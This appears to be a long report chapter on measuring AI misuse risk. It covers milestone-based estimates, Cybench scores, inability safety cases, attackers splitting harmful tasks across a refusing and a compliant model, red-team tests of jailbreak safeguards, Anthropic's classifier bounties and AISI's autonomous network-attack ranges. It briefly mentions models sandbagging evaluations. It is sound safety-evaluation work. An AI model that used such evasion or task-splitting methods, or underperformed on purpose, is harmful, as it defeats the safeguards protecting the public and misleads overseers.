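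One method uses milestones, intermediate results that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. For each milestone, testers use a human-written solution to start the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then record how often it reaches that milestone. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated success rate for the whole task. If an agent reaches each of four milestones one time in ten, its estimated chance of completing the task is one in 10,000, and a few hundred runs are enough for a rough estimate.

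Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten unaided runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Ten failures don't rule out a small chance of success, so Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for a single attempt at the whole task.

The other method is for tasks where the agent gets stuck even with milestones. At each step the model writes several possible next actions, and the testers sort them by how probable the model makes them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model needed. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimated chance of unaided success by

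1 / (i(i + 1))

That is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picks the second action at one step and the first action at two others, the estimate is 1/24.

Højmark and colleagues point out that this formula halves the estimate at each step even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion. In a ten-step task where almost any suggestion would work, the estimate would be at most 1 in 1,024, although the model would nearly always succeed alone. In their tests, the expert method's estimates correlated only weakly with the real success rates and were consistently too low.

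The guided run, like the hints in OpenAI's cyber tests, is more useful as evidence about a threat actor who could supply the same help. This use doesn't require converting the help into a probability.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) splits hacking tasks into parts. It has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, each with a series of questions that lead up to the flag. An agent might have to say which file contains the login details, then which file contains a flaw. It gets one attempt at each question and moves on whether or not its answer was right. The three scores are how often the agent finds the flag without the questions, how often it finds the flag with them, and what share of the questions it answers correctly.

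| Model | Flags found without questions | Flags found with questions | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows that scoring only the parts can be misleading. OpenAI's o1-preview answered more questions correctly than any other model but found only four of the 40 flags, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

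The questions also give away information. In one run, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained the flaw, but the next question named the file. GPT-4o answered the other four of the five questions correctly, including the one about the flag, for which it got full credit. But the run is no evidence that it could have found the flaw by itself.

The questions vary in how much they help. Each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points and each model had only one attempt, so most of the differences between the first two columns could be chance. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a different scaffold and took the best of three attempts, the questions raised its success rate from 20% to 27.5%. They also helped it solve a challenge that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, while the hardest challenge it solved without them had taken people 11 minutes.

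### How the estimates compared with real success rates

To check the milestone method, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents could sometimes complete from start to finish. They chose ten, mostly from GAIA, the benchmark Starace used to compare scaffolds. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times.

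The method's accuracy depended on how success was defined. When a run had to produce the right value at every milestone in the right order, the real success rate fell outside the method's margin of error on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the real rate fell outside that margin on seven tasks, and the method's estimates were too low. The second comparison is the relevant one for misuse because an attacker cares only about the final result.

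The estimates were too low because the method assumes a single sequence of milestones, and the agents had found other routes. Højmark and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours the method. Its estimates could therefore be further off for open-ended work such as finding a way into a network.

Their experiment was also an easier test of the method because they started later milestones from the agent's own successful runs, while Phuong and colleagues had used solutions written by people. Their experiment therefore can't show how much a tidy, human-written starting point changes an agent's score.

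An agent may also do worse on a whole task than its scores on the separate stages suggest. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, each from a clean start. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 72% for the whole task. If the agent completes both stages in only 30% of continuous runs, something about the longer run accounts for the difference of 42 percentage points. The paper recommends calculating the product before running the whole task, so that nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the result.

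A red team also can't tell from a low score on the whole task which ability is missing. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes long security tasks on which Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing what it had obtained earlier. Checkpoints along the way showed that it had mostly failed to obtain anything it could reuse, so the tasks had hardly tested that skill.

### The arithmetic of four steps

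Suppose an attack has four steps and a model has a 0.7 chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. If they aren't, the chance could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

It would be 0.7 if the same thing decided every step. The model might understand the target's software in 70% of runs and then complete all four steps, and in the other 30% complete none. It would be 0 if the failures were spread over different runs. Each step fails in 30% of runs, and four times 30% is 120%, which is enough for at least one failure in every run. This could happen if the model chose one of several approaches at the start and each approach failed at a different step. For k steps with chances p₁ to pₖ, the limits are

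max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ chance of completing all k ≤ the smallest p

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact chance of completing the whole task if each rate is the chance that the agent passes a step after passing all the earlier ones in the same run. If testers prepare the starting points themselves, they measure different rates, and the product may be wrong.

Splitting a task into parts removes some of the work a real attack requires. An agent given a list of milestones doesn't have to plan what to do next. If it starts each part from a clean, correct solution to the previous one, it also doesn't have to keep track of what it did earlier or deal with mistakes that went unnoticed at the time. Both differences make the product of the parts' success rates too high as an estimate for the whole task. Other routes to the goal make it too low, as in Højmark's experiment,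 and so do retries. Because these errors run in opposite directions and their sizes depend on the task, a tester can't correct for them with a fixed factor.

Small differences in success rate per step also become large ones over a long task. If the steps are independent, an agent with a 99% chance of success at each one would complete a 32-step attack (the length of the simulated network attack covered in a later section) about 72% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, it would succeed about 3% of the time. A model that looks only slightly better when tested on single steps could therefore be far more dangerous.

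### What happens when the attacker can retry

How much retries help depends on how much progress a failure erases. With eight tries in total, each at a single step, an attacker facing the same four independent steps has about a 53% chance of finishing if every failure sends them back to the beginning, and about a 94% chance if they keep every step they have completed. NIST contrasts an attacker on their own machine, who keeps most of their progress, with one on a closely watched network, who may have to start again.

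*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to work out what can be inferred about a persistent attacker from a record of only failures. Its example is the "Implement paper" record, which has ten failures at each of four milestones. The paper calculates how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 tries (185 by a computer-assisted calculation) if every failure erases all progress, but ten if the attacker keeps their progress.

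The calculation for 169 is fairly short. If all the milestones are equally hard, a pass rate p would produce forty failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^40. At 97.5% confidence, the highest p still consistent with the record is the one that makes this probability 1/40, which is about 0.088. An attacker who loses everything at each failure needs four successes in a row. In B tries, such a run can start in at most B − 3 places, so

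chance of finishing ≤ (B − 3) × 0.088⁴

The right-hand side stays below 1% up to B = 169. Unequal pass rates would make the product of the four rates smaller, so the limit also holds for them. An attacker who keeps their progress needs only four successes anywhere among the tries, and at the same pass rate, the chance of getting them first exceeds 1% on the eleventh try.

Ten tries give very little reassurance about an attacker with an automated agent, who could probably make that many in an hour. Collecting more failures soon becomes impractical. To show that four milestones have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completion over a million tries, testers would need about 1,200 failures without a success if every failure erases the attacker's progress, but about 16 million if the attacker keeps that progress. A developer who reports that a model failed every step should therefore say how many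 retries the conclusion allows for and what a real attacker would lose by failing.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that even these figures depend on assumptions the test does not check. Whatever has happened earlier in a real attack, the model must be no more likely to pass a step than it is from the testers' starting point. It must not be able to bypass the milestones. It also must not improve between tries, or have a hidden aptitude for some targets that makes it succeed at every step against them. Højmark's results give reason to doubt that real tasks have only one route.

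### From failing the parts to being unable to do the whole

Developers have used decomposition to argue that a model is safe to release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Its conclusion is that a model is too weak to add unacceptably to cyber risk, "even absent any safeguards". They call this an inability argument, and consider it the simplest kind of safety case.

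The argument first splits cyber risk into a list of risk models, each made up of a threat actor, a kind of attack and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then divides each risk model into proxy tasks. For the non-expert, these are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them. The AI model must not enable the non-expert to perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.

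An attacker needs only one of the risk models to work, so the developer has to show that the model doesn't help enough with any of them. But an attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it, so a low enough score on either set of challenges should be sufficient evidence.

No developer can test every alternative, so Goemans and colleagues suggest focusing on the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't help with them is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is sensible, but the ranking is based on what human attackers find difficult, and a model may be unexpectedly good at something people find hard. For attacks unlike any seen before, the template relies on monitoring after release and withdrawing the model if necessary, but a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights are open.

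A model's failure on one step implies failure on the whole task only if the attacker needs the model for that step. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them is still useful to someone who can exploit them, hire someone who can, or download a tool that does. The argument therefore depends on the threat actor in the risk model. A poor score at exploiting flaws is reassuring if that actor is a non-expert working alone, but much less so if the non-expert has skilled help.

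The challenges also have to predict performance on real systems, and the pass mark has to separate useful help from useless help. To set that mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Testers must put enough work into elicitation to match the threat actor, which is hard to guarantee for a state that could fine-tune the model on a private collection of flaws. Goemans and colleagues warn about interaction effects, in which abilities that look modest separately achieve more together than their scores would predict. They also note that developers have a commercial incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

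The template treats each of these claims as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in future. As with the steps of a task, these probabilities would multiply, so a developer who was 90% sure of each of five independent assumptions would have only a 59% chance of being right about all five.

The AI Security Institute, a government body that helped to write the template, expects it to work only for fairly weak models. According to the institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence in the inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, and developers of more capable models will also have to argue that their safeguards prevent misuse. Attackers who disguise their requests make it harder to argue that safeguards work.

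### Harmful aims split into harmless requests

A harmful project often consists of difficult parts that are harmless on their own and easier parts that are plainly malicious. An attacker can give the difficult parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the malicious parts to a weaker model that doesn't, without having to make the strong model break its rules. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested how well this works.

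The researchers used four tasks: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, writing malicious scripts, making explicit images and writing posts to turn particular people against a politician. A person decided how to divide the work for the code and images, while the weaker model decided for the scripts and posts. The researchers also tested each model alone, both on the whole task and on the divided task with that model doing every part. The second control shows whether any improvement came from combining models or just from splitting the task.

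| Task | Weaker model | Stronger model | Best success rate of either alone | Success rate together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 43% |
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 50% |
| Malicious scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images of unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 30% |

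Splitting the task without a second model helped little in these cases. Llama 2 70B, for example, went from 2% to 3% on the code. When they worked alone, the stronger Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the weaker models nearly always answered but often couldn't do the work. Some pairings didn't help. Mixtral did no better on the code with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, than alone.

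Combining models helped most on the hardest task. It raised the success rate by 5 percentage points for posts aimed at one person and by 33 points for posts that had to work on two people at once. But GPT-4 simulated these people, predicting how each would react based on old posts from a disinformation campaign, so the experiment is weak evidence about persuading real people.

GPT-4 also judged the code and the scripts, and Claude 3 Opus had written the tasks. Professional judges might have given different scores, but errors in judging are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. A more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak the stronger models. A good jailbreak might have got more out of Claude alone than the combination did. Their results show that attackers can combine models, but not whether this was the best option even in 2024. Researchers have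 since studied attackers who spread their requests over many conversations or accounts to avoid detection, and a later section covers a real espionage campaign whose operators split up their work.

A developer who tests one model alone can therefore get a misleadingly good result. Claude 3 Opus scored 0% on the flawed code and would have passed a red-teaming exercise that looked for harmful outputs. But adding it to Llama 2 70B raised the attacker's success rate by about 40 percentage points. The test has to measure what an attacker can accomplish with every available tool, including other models.

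Such a result also goes out of date when another company releases a model, because a guarded model that adds little today might add a lot once attackers can download a more capable model to pair with it. Jones and colleagues found that success rates generally rose as either model improved, and they want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use. The number of pairs grows quickly, since ten models make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. A red team could keep the work manageable by pairing each new model with the few most capable models that comply with harmful requests.

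### Testing a helpful-only model instead

A harmful project can be disguised in far more ways than a red team can try. A developer can avoid much of this work by having the team attempt the whole project openly with a helpful-only model. That model should be able to give any answer that an attacker could get from the guarded model through harmless-looking requests. If a capable team fails with the helpful-only model, a similar attacker shouldn't be able to succeed with the guarded one by disguising the requests or spreading them over a hundred accounts. This is the reasoning behind testing for inability "even absent any safeguards".

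The shortcut works only if the team may also split the task. A helpful-only model can fail at a long project when asked for it all at once but still do each part well when a person plans the work and combines the results. Claude 3 Haiku's success rate on the malicious scripts rose from 4% to 11% when it worked through the task in parts, with no second model involved. Haiku refused some requests, so part of the gain may have come from avoiding refusals. But better planning could also raise the success rate of a model that never refuses, and an automated test that gives the model only one instruction would miss that gain.

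The shortcut also misses what other models contribute. On the scripts, Haiku and Mixtral reached 18% together, but neither exceeded 11% alone, even with the task split. Haiku's refusals may again explain some of this, but two models can also have different strengths, such as access to different tools or training in different subjects. Removing one model's refusals doesn't give it the other's abilities, so a red team with a helpful-only model should be free to use any other model the threat actor could get.

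A third gap is that a helpful-only model may still underperform, as models did in the contest Taylor and colleagues ran. If the training that makes a model helpful-only also makes it less capable, the guarded version might give better answers to harmless-looking requests. The developer can check this by comparing the two versions on ordinary tasks that neither refuses.

When the red team succeeds with the helpful-only model, it still has to test the safeguards. To do this, it splits the project between the guarded model and a weaker but compliant model, which does the parts the guarded one refuses. Suppose the weaker model completes 5% of the harmful tasks alone, 35% with the guarded model, and 40% with the helpful-only version. The stronger model would then add 35 percentage points without safeguards and 30 with them. Its refusals would prevent only about a seventh of the harm it could do,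 even if it had refused every openly harmful request in the test.

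## A safeguard test that gives the red team easier conditions than a novice attacker

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument has to argue that its safeguards will stop attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do so. The paper is a proposal about a hypothetical developer and reports no red-teaming results.

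This developer assumes that some people will get past its safeguards. It measures how many hours a red team needs to do this under easier conditions than a real attacker would face, then estimates how much that delay would reduce the harm.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker is a novice, defined by Clymer and colleagues as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. A project counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker for gpt-oss, so it should be easier to hire a red team that is at least as capable as this novice. But the definition limits experience only in the harmful field, such as biology, so a novice could still be very good at getting past safeguards.

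The novice faces several safeguards at once. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and separate models called classifiers screen every request and response. The developer closes the accounts of users who keep making suspicious requests, uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new ones, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays people to report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and classifiers to resist the jailbreaks it has found.

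Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. The red team then tries to get the guarded model to answer them.

### What the developer concedes to the red team

The estimate is cautious if the red team needs no more hours than a novice would. Several of the rules are meant to save the team time.

Red team members may choose any request and take them in any order. They can reword a request, split it up, and combine parts of answers from different conversations. A novice needs particular answers in a particular sequence, and one answer that stays blocked could hold up the whole project. The choice saves the red team more time when the requests differ more in difficulty, and they can differ greatly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran on its own classifiers, in which more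 than 30 reports answered the easiest of ten questions and only four answered the hardest.

The team also gets feedback on every submission. A grader compares the answer with what the helpful-only model gives for the same request and returns a score between 0 and 1. Team members can resubmit any number of times, but only at a limited rate, such as once every five minutes. A novice has no such grader and could lose weeks trying out a bad answer.

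Clymer and colleagues consider two other arrangements. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, but only until the team learns the right answers, which it will after a few rounds of testing. Giving the team the answers in advance would make the test even easier for its members, because they could see exactly where the model had gone wrong.

Feedback also teaches people to please the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in Anthropic's bounty mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than their scores implied. This error is acceptable in a cautious estimate because it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

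When a red team member does something that would have got their account banned, the developer tells them and adds hours to their total instead of banning them. Clymer and colleagues prefer this because repeated bans would leave the team less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. It should also make the estimate more conservative, since the team carries on where a novice might give up, and a novice risks being reported to the police as well as losing time.

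That holds only if the penalty for a ban is no greater than the setback a ban would cause a real attacker. To help set the penalty, a second red team tries to get round the identity checks. This team cannot use illegal methods, so it may take longer than a criminal would, and a penalty based on its time would then make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues want experts to correct for the illegal methods, so part of the result rests on judgement about methods that were not tested.

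The test is meant to give the red team the same outside help a novice could get, including the internet, other AI models, research papers, social media, hired online workers, black markets and a cash budget. If somebody is selling a working jailbreak for, say, $500, a team barred from buying it would spend days on something a novice could get in minutes. Access to other models also lets the team imitate attackers who combine a guarded model with a weaker, compliant one, as Jones and colleagues did.

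Team members must know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice will, and have at least as much access to them. If the developer plans to publish a description of its filters at release, the team gets it beforehand. Any extra knowledge saves the team hours of probing, which makes the estimate lower and therefore more cautious.

One rule restricts the red team more than a real attacker. After release the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours, but in the test it does so every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Without this rule, a team member who found a good jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests before the next patch. Clymer and colleagues still call the rule conservative, because in their example experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. That seems doubtful, since a novice who expected the jailbreak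 to stop working could collect twenty answers in an afternoon and use them over the following weeks. The novice couldn't ask follow-up questions until something had gone wrong, when the jailbreak might no longer work, so the rule may be roughly fair, but it doesn't give the red team an advantage.

### Recruitment, pay and conflicts of interest

These easier conditions help little if the red team isn't skilled or isn't trying. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, who should be better at it than a typical novice. They would also use a public bounty to add people with more varied backgrounds, who may try things that the contractors wouldn't.

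The contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while the bounty participants receive money only for requests they fulfil. To keep contractors from getting bored, the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. This raises the team's average skill, but it could also push people to use reliable tricks instead of slow, original ones.

How a bonus is structured affects how hard people look for attacks. Anthropic's bounty paid for an answer once it reached half the score of an average answer from a helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks with better incentives. A bonus that keeps rising until the answer is complete would give them a reason to keep improving their attacks.

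Team members should not own shares in the developer or stand to gain much from the model's release, because they would then profit from failing. Clymer and colleagues also mention the developer's own employees, who may not want to delay a launch. A ban on shares doesn't remove every such motive, since a contractor who hopes for another contract may be just as reluctant to delay the client's product.

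Apart from the regular patches, the developer is also not allowed to train the safeguards on the red team's attempts. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping this team without improving against anyone else.

### The curve of requests against hours

The test produces a curve for each team member, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours evading the safeguards. The developer adds the time penalties for bans, combines the curves, and extends them beyond the end of the test.

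Suppose a team member fulfils 10 requests in 40 hours and does two things that would have led to a ban, each of which adds 5 hours. The adjusted total is 40 + 2 × 5 = 50 hours, or 5 hours per request instead of 4.

The average time per request doesn't show whether later requests take less time than earlier ones. One person might reach 10 requests in 50 hours by spending 5 hours on each. Another might spend 40 hours finding a method that works on everything, and then an hour on each request. Both average 5 hours per request, but if they continue in the same way, the first will need 100 hours for 20 requests and the second only 60. The second person is much more dangerous on a long project, and the developer will miss this if it stops the test at 50 hours and extrapolates from the average. Frequent patching is supposed to prevent the second pattern by breaking the method before it has saved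 the attacker any time.

### From hours to risk

Five hours per request may be a serious obstacle or a minor one, depending on how much time the model saves and how long attackers are willing to work. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in an "uplift model", which calculates how much harm the assistant, with its safeguards in place, adds to the harm people would cause without it.

For each situation (no assistant, an unguarded one, a guarded one), the expected harm in a year is

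R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage a successful one does. The chance that an attempt of t hours succeeds is p(t), and f(t) describes how many hours attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. The paper's formula for the case without an assistant contains the success rate for the unguarded assistant. This must be a misprint, because it would make the uplift negative whenever the safeguards slowed anyone down.

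The red team's curve comes in through p(t) for the guarded assistant. If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests an hour, r requests take r/Q hours. With safeguards, the same progress also takes E(r) hours of evasion, the figure from the red team's curve. So

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

To continue the invented example, suppose a novice makes one request for every 10 hours of work. Ten requests take 100 hours with an unguarded assistant and 150 with a guarded one, so the novice has the same chance of success after 100 unguarded hours as after 150 guarded ones. Suppose that chance is 1%, and that it rises to 4% after 200 unguarded hours or 300 guarded ones. Suppose also that half of the attempts last 150 hours and half last 300.

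| Length of attempt | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 hours | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 300 hours | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | 1.25% | 5% | 2.5% |

With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.25 without the assistant, 1 with the unguarded version and 0.5 with the guarded one. The safeguards cut what the assistant adds from 0.75 successes a year to 0.25. The developer can multiply the added successes by D and compare the result with the most risk it is prepared to accept.

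The result is very sensitive to how many hours are added for each ban. If each ban adds 30 hours, the same red-team performance comes to 100 hours, or 10 hours a request. A novice would then get only 15 requests out of a 300-hour attempt, the same number as in 150 hours without safeguards, and would have a 2% chance of success. That equals the chance with no assistant, so the model would seem to contribute nothing to the longer attempts, even though the red team got through the filters just as quickly as before.

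Most of the other inputs come from surveys of experts. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false, but they maintain that a developer can set all of them cautiously. This is easy enough for some assumptions, but harder for the assumption that novices ask the same questions in the same order whatever the safeguards. Real novices could save the guarded model for the few questions that other sources can't answer, and so spend far fewer hours on evasion than the formula allows. Clymer and colleagues also warn against too much caution, because evaluations that keep "crying wolf" burden developers for no benefit.

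The method suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. If attackers need only a few answers, a delay of 5 hours for each does little to stop them, and the developer may not have time to react. Clymer and colleagues do not resolve how to handle such cases. They also expect the method to be difficult to apply to harms like hacking, which can be done in so many ways that no set of requests could represent them all. For these, they suggest testing requests that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses.

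### When a red team can stand in for every attacker

Clymer gives the general reasoning behind such tests in the Redwood Research post that also sets conditions for fine-tuning to remove sandbagging. The developer substitutes a red team for the people it is worried about. If the team has more labour and skill than they do, and the deployed model and its surroundings don't change, then what the team achieves is an upper limit on what those people could achieve. His example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and are probably more skilled individually.

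The comparison fails for the open-source community as a whole, because no developer can hire a team more capable than everyone who works on AI models. These people keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods, which change the deployment even if they mean no harm, and the developer can't recall an open-weight model in response.

For a model on the developer's own servers, Clymer proposes dividing the future into short, fixed periods and repeating the test in each. The red team reads the same publications as a lone attacker, so it keeps up with new attack methods. The developer still has to allow for methods that might appear between two tests, as METR does with its safety margin.

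Even for a hosted model, the public can find a jailbreak that the red team misses, because many more people are trying. Suppose one person in a thousand can find a jailbreak that works on almost every request. A team of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while 10,000 curious users almost certainly include several. If one of them posts the method online, a novice needs no skill to use it. The safety case doesn't protect against this, because it requires only that team members be more competent on average than individual novices.

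In Clymer and colleagues' plan, red-teaming continues after release, for months if necessary, and the team can search for published jailbreaks and buy others. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They checked this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely discussed.

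### The UK principles

The safety case builds on guidance that UK AISI published on 4 February 2025, about four months earlier. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions for developers, and UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises its five steps. Clymer and colleagues follow them in order:

| Step in the UK principles | What the hypothetical developer does |
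|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the threat actor and any assumptions | Commits to keeping the risk from novices below a set limit |
| Describe the planned safeguards | Lists refusals, classifiers, identity checks, bans, a bounty and patching |
| Gather and document evidence that they work | Runs the red-team test and the separate test of bans, and puts the results into the uplift model |
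| Plan regular reassessment | Continues testing after release and corrects problems within a month |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | Writes the safety case |

In the second step, UK AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output, safeguards that keep threat actors off the system, and maintenance that keeps both working. A developer that tested only its filters would leave out the other two kinds. The principles don't cover protection against theft of the model.

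UK AISI also wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. This would help with a conflict of interest that the rules on shares don't address. The developer wants to release the model, and it also chooses the requests, sets the time penalty for bans and picks the experts. An outsider could at least ask how the result changes if that penalty is 5 hours or 30.

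The principles are general enough to fit many kinds of misuse, and they leave developers to decide how much evidence is enough. The uplift model is one way to decide. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several approaches, alongside showing that a model is too weak to need safeguards and making society more resistant to the harm.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

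Two exercises on Anthropic's classifiers show how the size of the red team can affect the result. In both, people tried to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues describe the first, a bounty. Anthropic's post on the same research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the second, a public challenge in February 2025.

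| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Hours per person | About 26 | About 11 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

The challenge had more participants than the bounty but probably involved fewer hours. Its hours can look higher because Anthropic usually describes the bounty as "over 3,000" hours, the bottom of the estimated range. Sharma and colleagues warn that their estimate of the bounty's hours may be too high, since they calibrated it on self-reported hours.

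The headcounts aren't quite comparable either. The bounty counted people as active only if they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The challenge's count of 339 equals the number of people who got past its first question, so it apparently excludes those who tried that question and failed.

More participants may explain why the challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty did not, but so could chance. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would include no such person about 58% of the time. At one discovery per 3,700 hours, a team would work for 4,720 hours without a discovery about 28% of the time. By either calculation, the bounty's result is compatible with safeguards no stronger than those that failed in the challenge.

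The systems differed too. The bounty's ten questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the challenge covered only chemical weapons. The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. By the time of the challenge, Anthropic had improved its classifiers, and a version built to block chemical weapons information raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic does not say which version it used in the challenge. If it used the improved one, people may have succeeded partly because the filters blocked much less.

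Participants in the challenge also got more feedback. For most of the bounty, participants could submit a set of answers, learn which passed, and try once more. In the challenge, an automated grader judged answers as people went along. Anthropic says this feedback made the challenge easier than a real attack. It says the same of leaving the classifiers unchanged all week, since in practice it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses they found. Clymer and colleagues would keep the generous feedback but make fixing weaknesses part of the test.

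One bounty report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker could have used the fault, so a safety case for the whole system would have to count it for as long as it existed.

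*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's successor system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. People spent more than twice as long on the public challenge, and nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. If they spread their hours evenly over the week, those five days amount to about 2,600 hours, so nobody would have succeeded if the challenge had stopped at 1,700 hours.

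## Cyberattack tests and a documented espionage campaign

Clymer and colleagues' method suits hacking poorly, but testers can give a model a whole practice network and see how far it gets, as AISI did with leading models in 2026. AISI's results can be compared with a real attack. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

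### The 32-step network attack

AISI built a cyber range, "The Last Ones", that simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines. McFadyen and colleagues describe the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. A model has to explore the network, steal passwords, take over one machine after another and work out what unfamiliar programs do. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a person would need about 20 hours.

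The models worked without human help. AISI gave them a fairly simple scaffold, a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. When the record of earlier work became too long for a model to read at once, software condensed it.

AISI does not state whether Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off their models' safeguards for these runs. Any safeguards that were on did not stop the models that completed the attack, but refusals may have contributed to some of the failures. Open-weight models rarely refused, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some shorter tasks, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

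Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, and published those results and the ones for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table also shows completions of AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which involves the systems that run industrial equipment.

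| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

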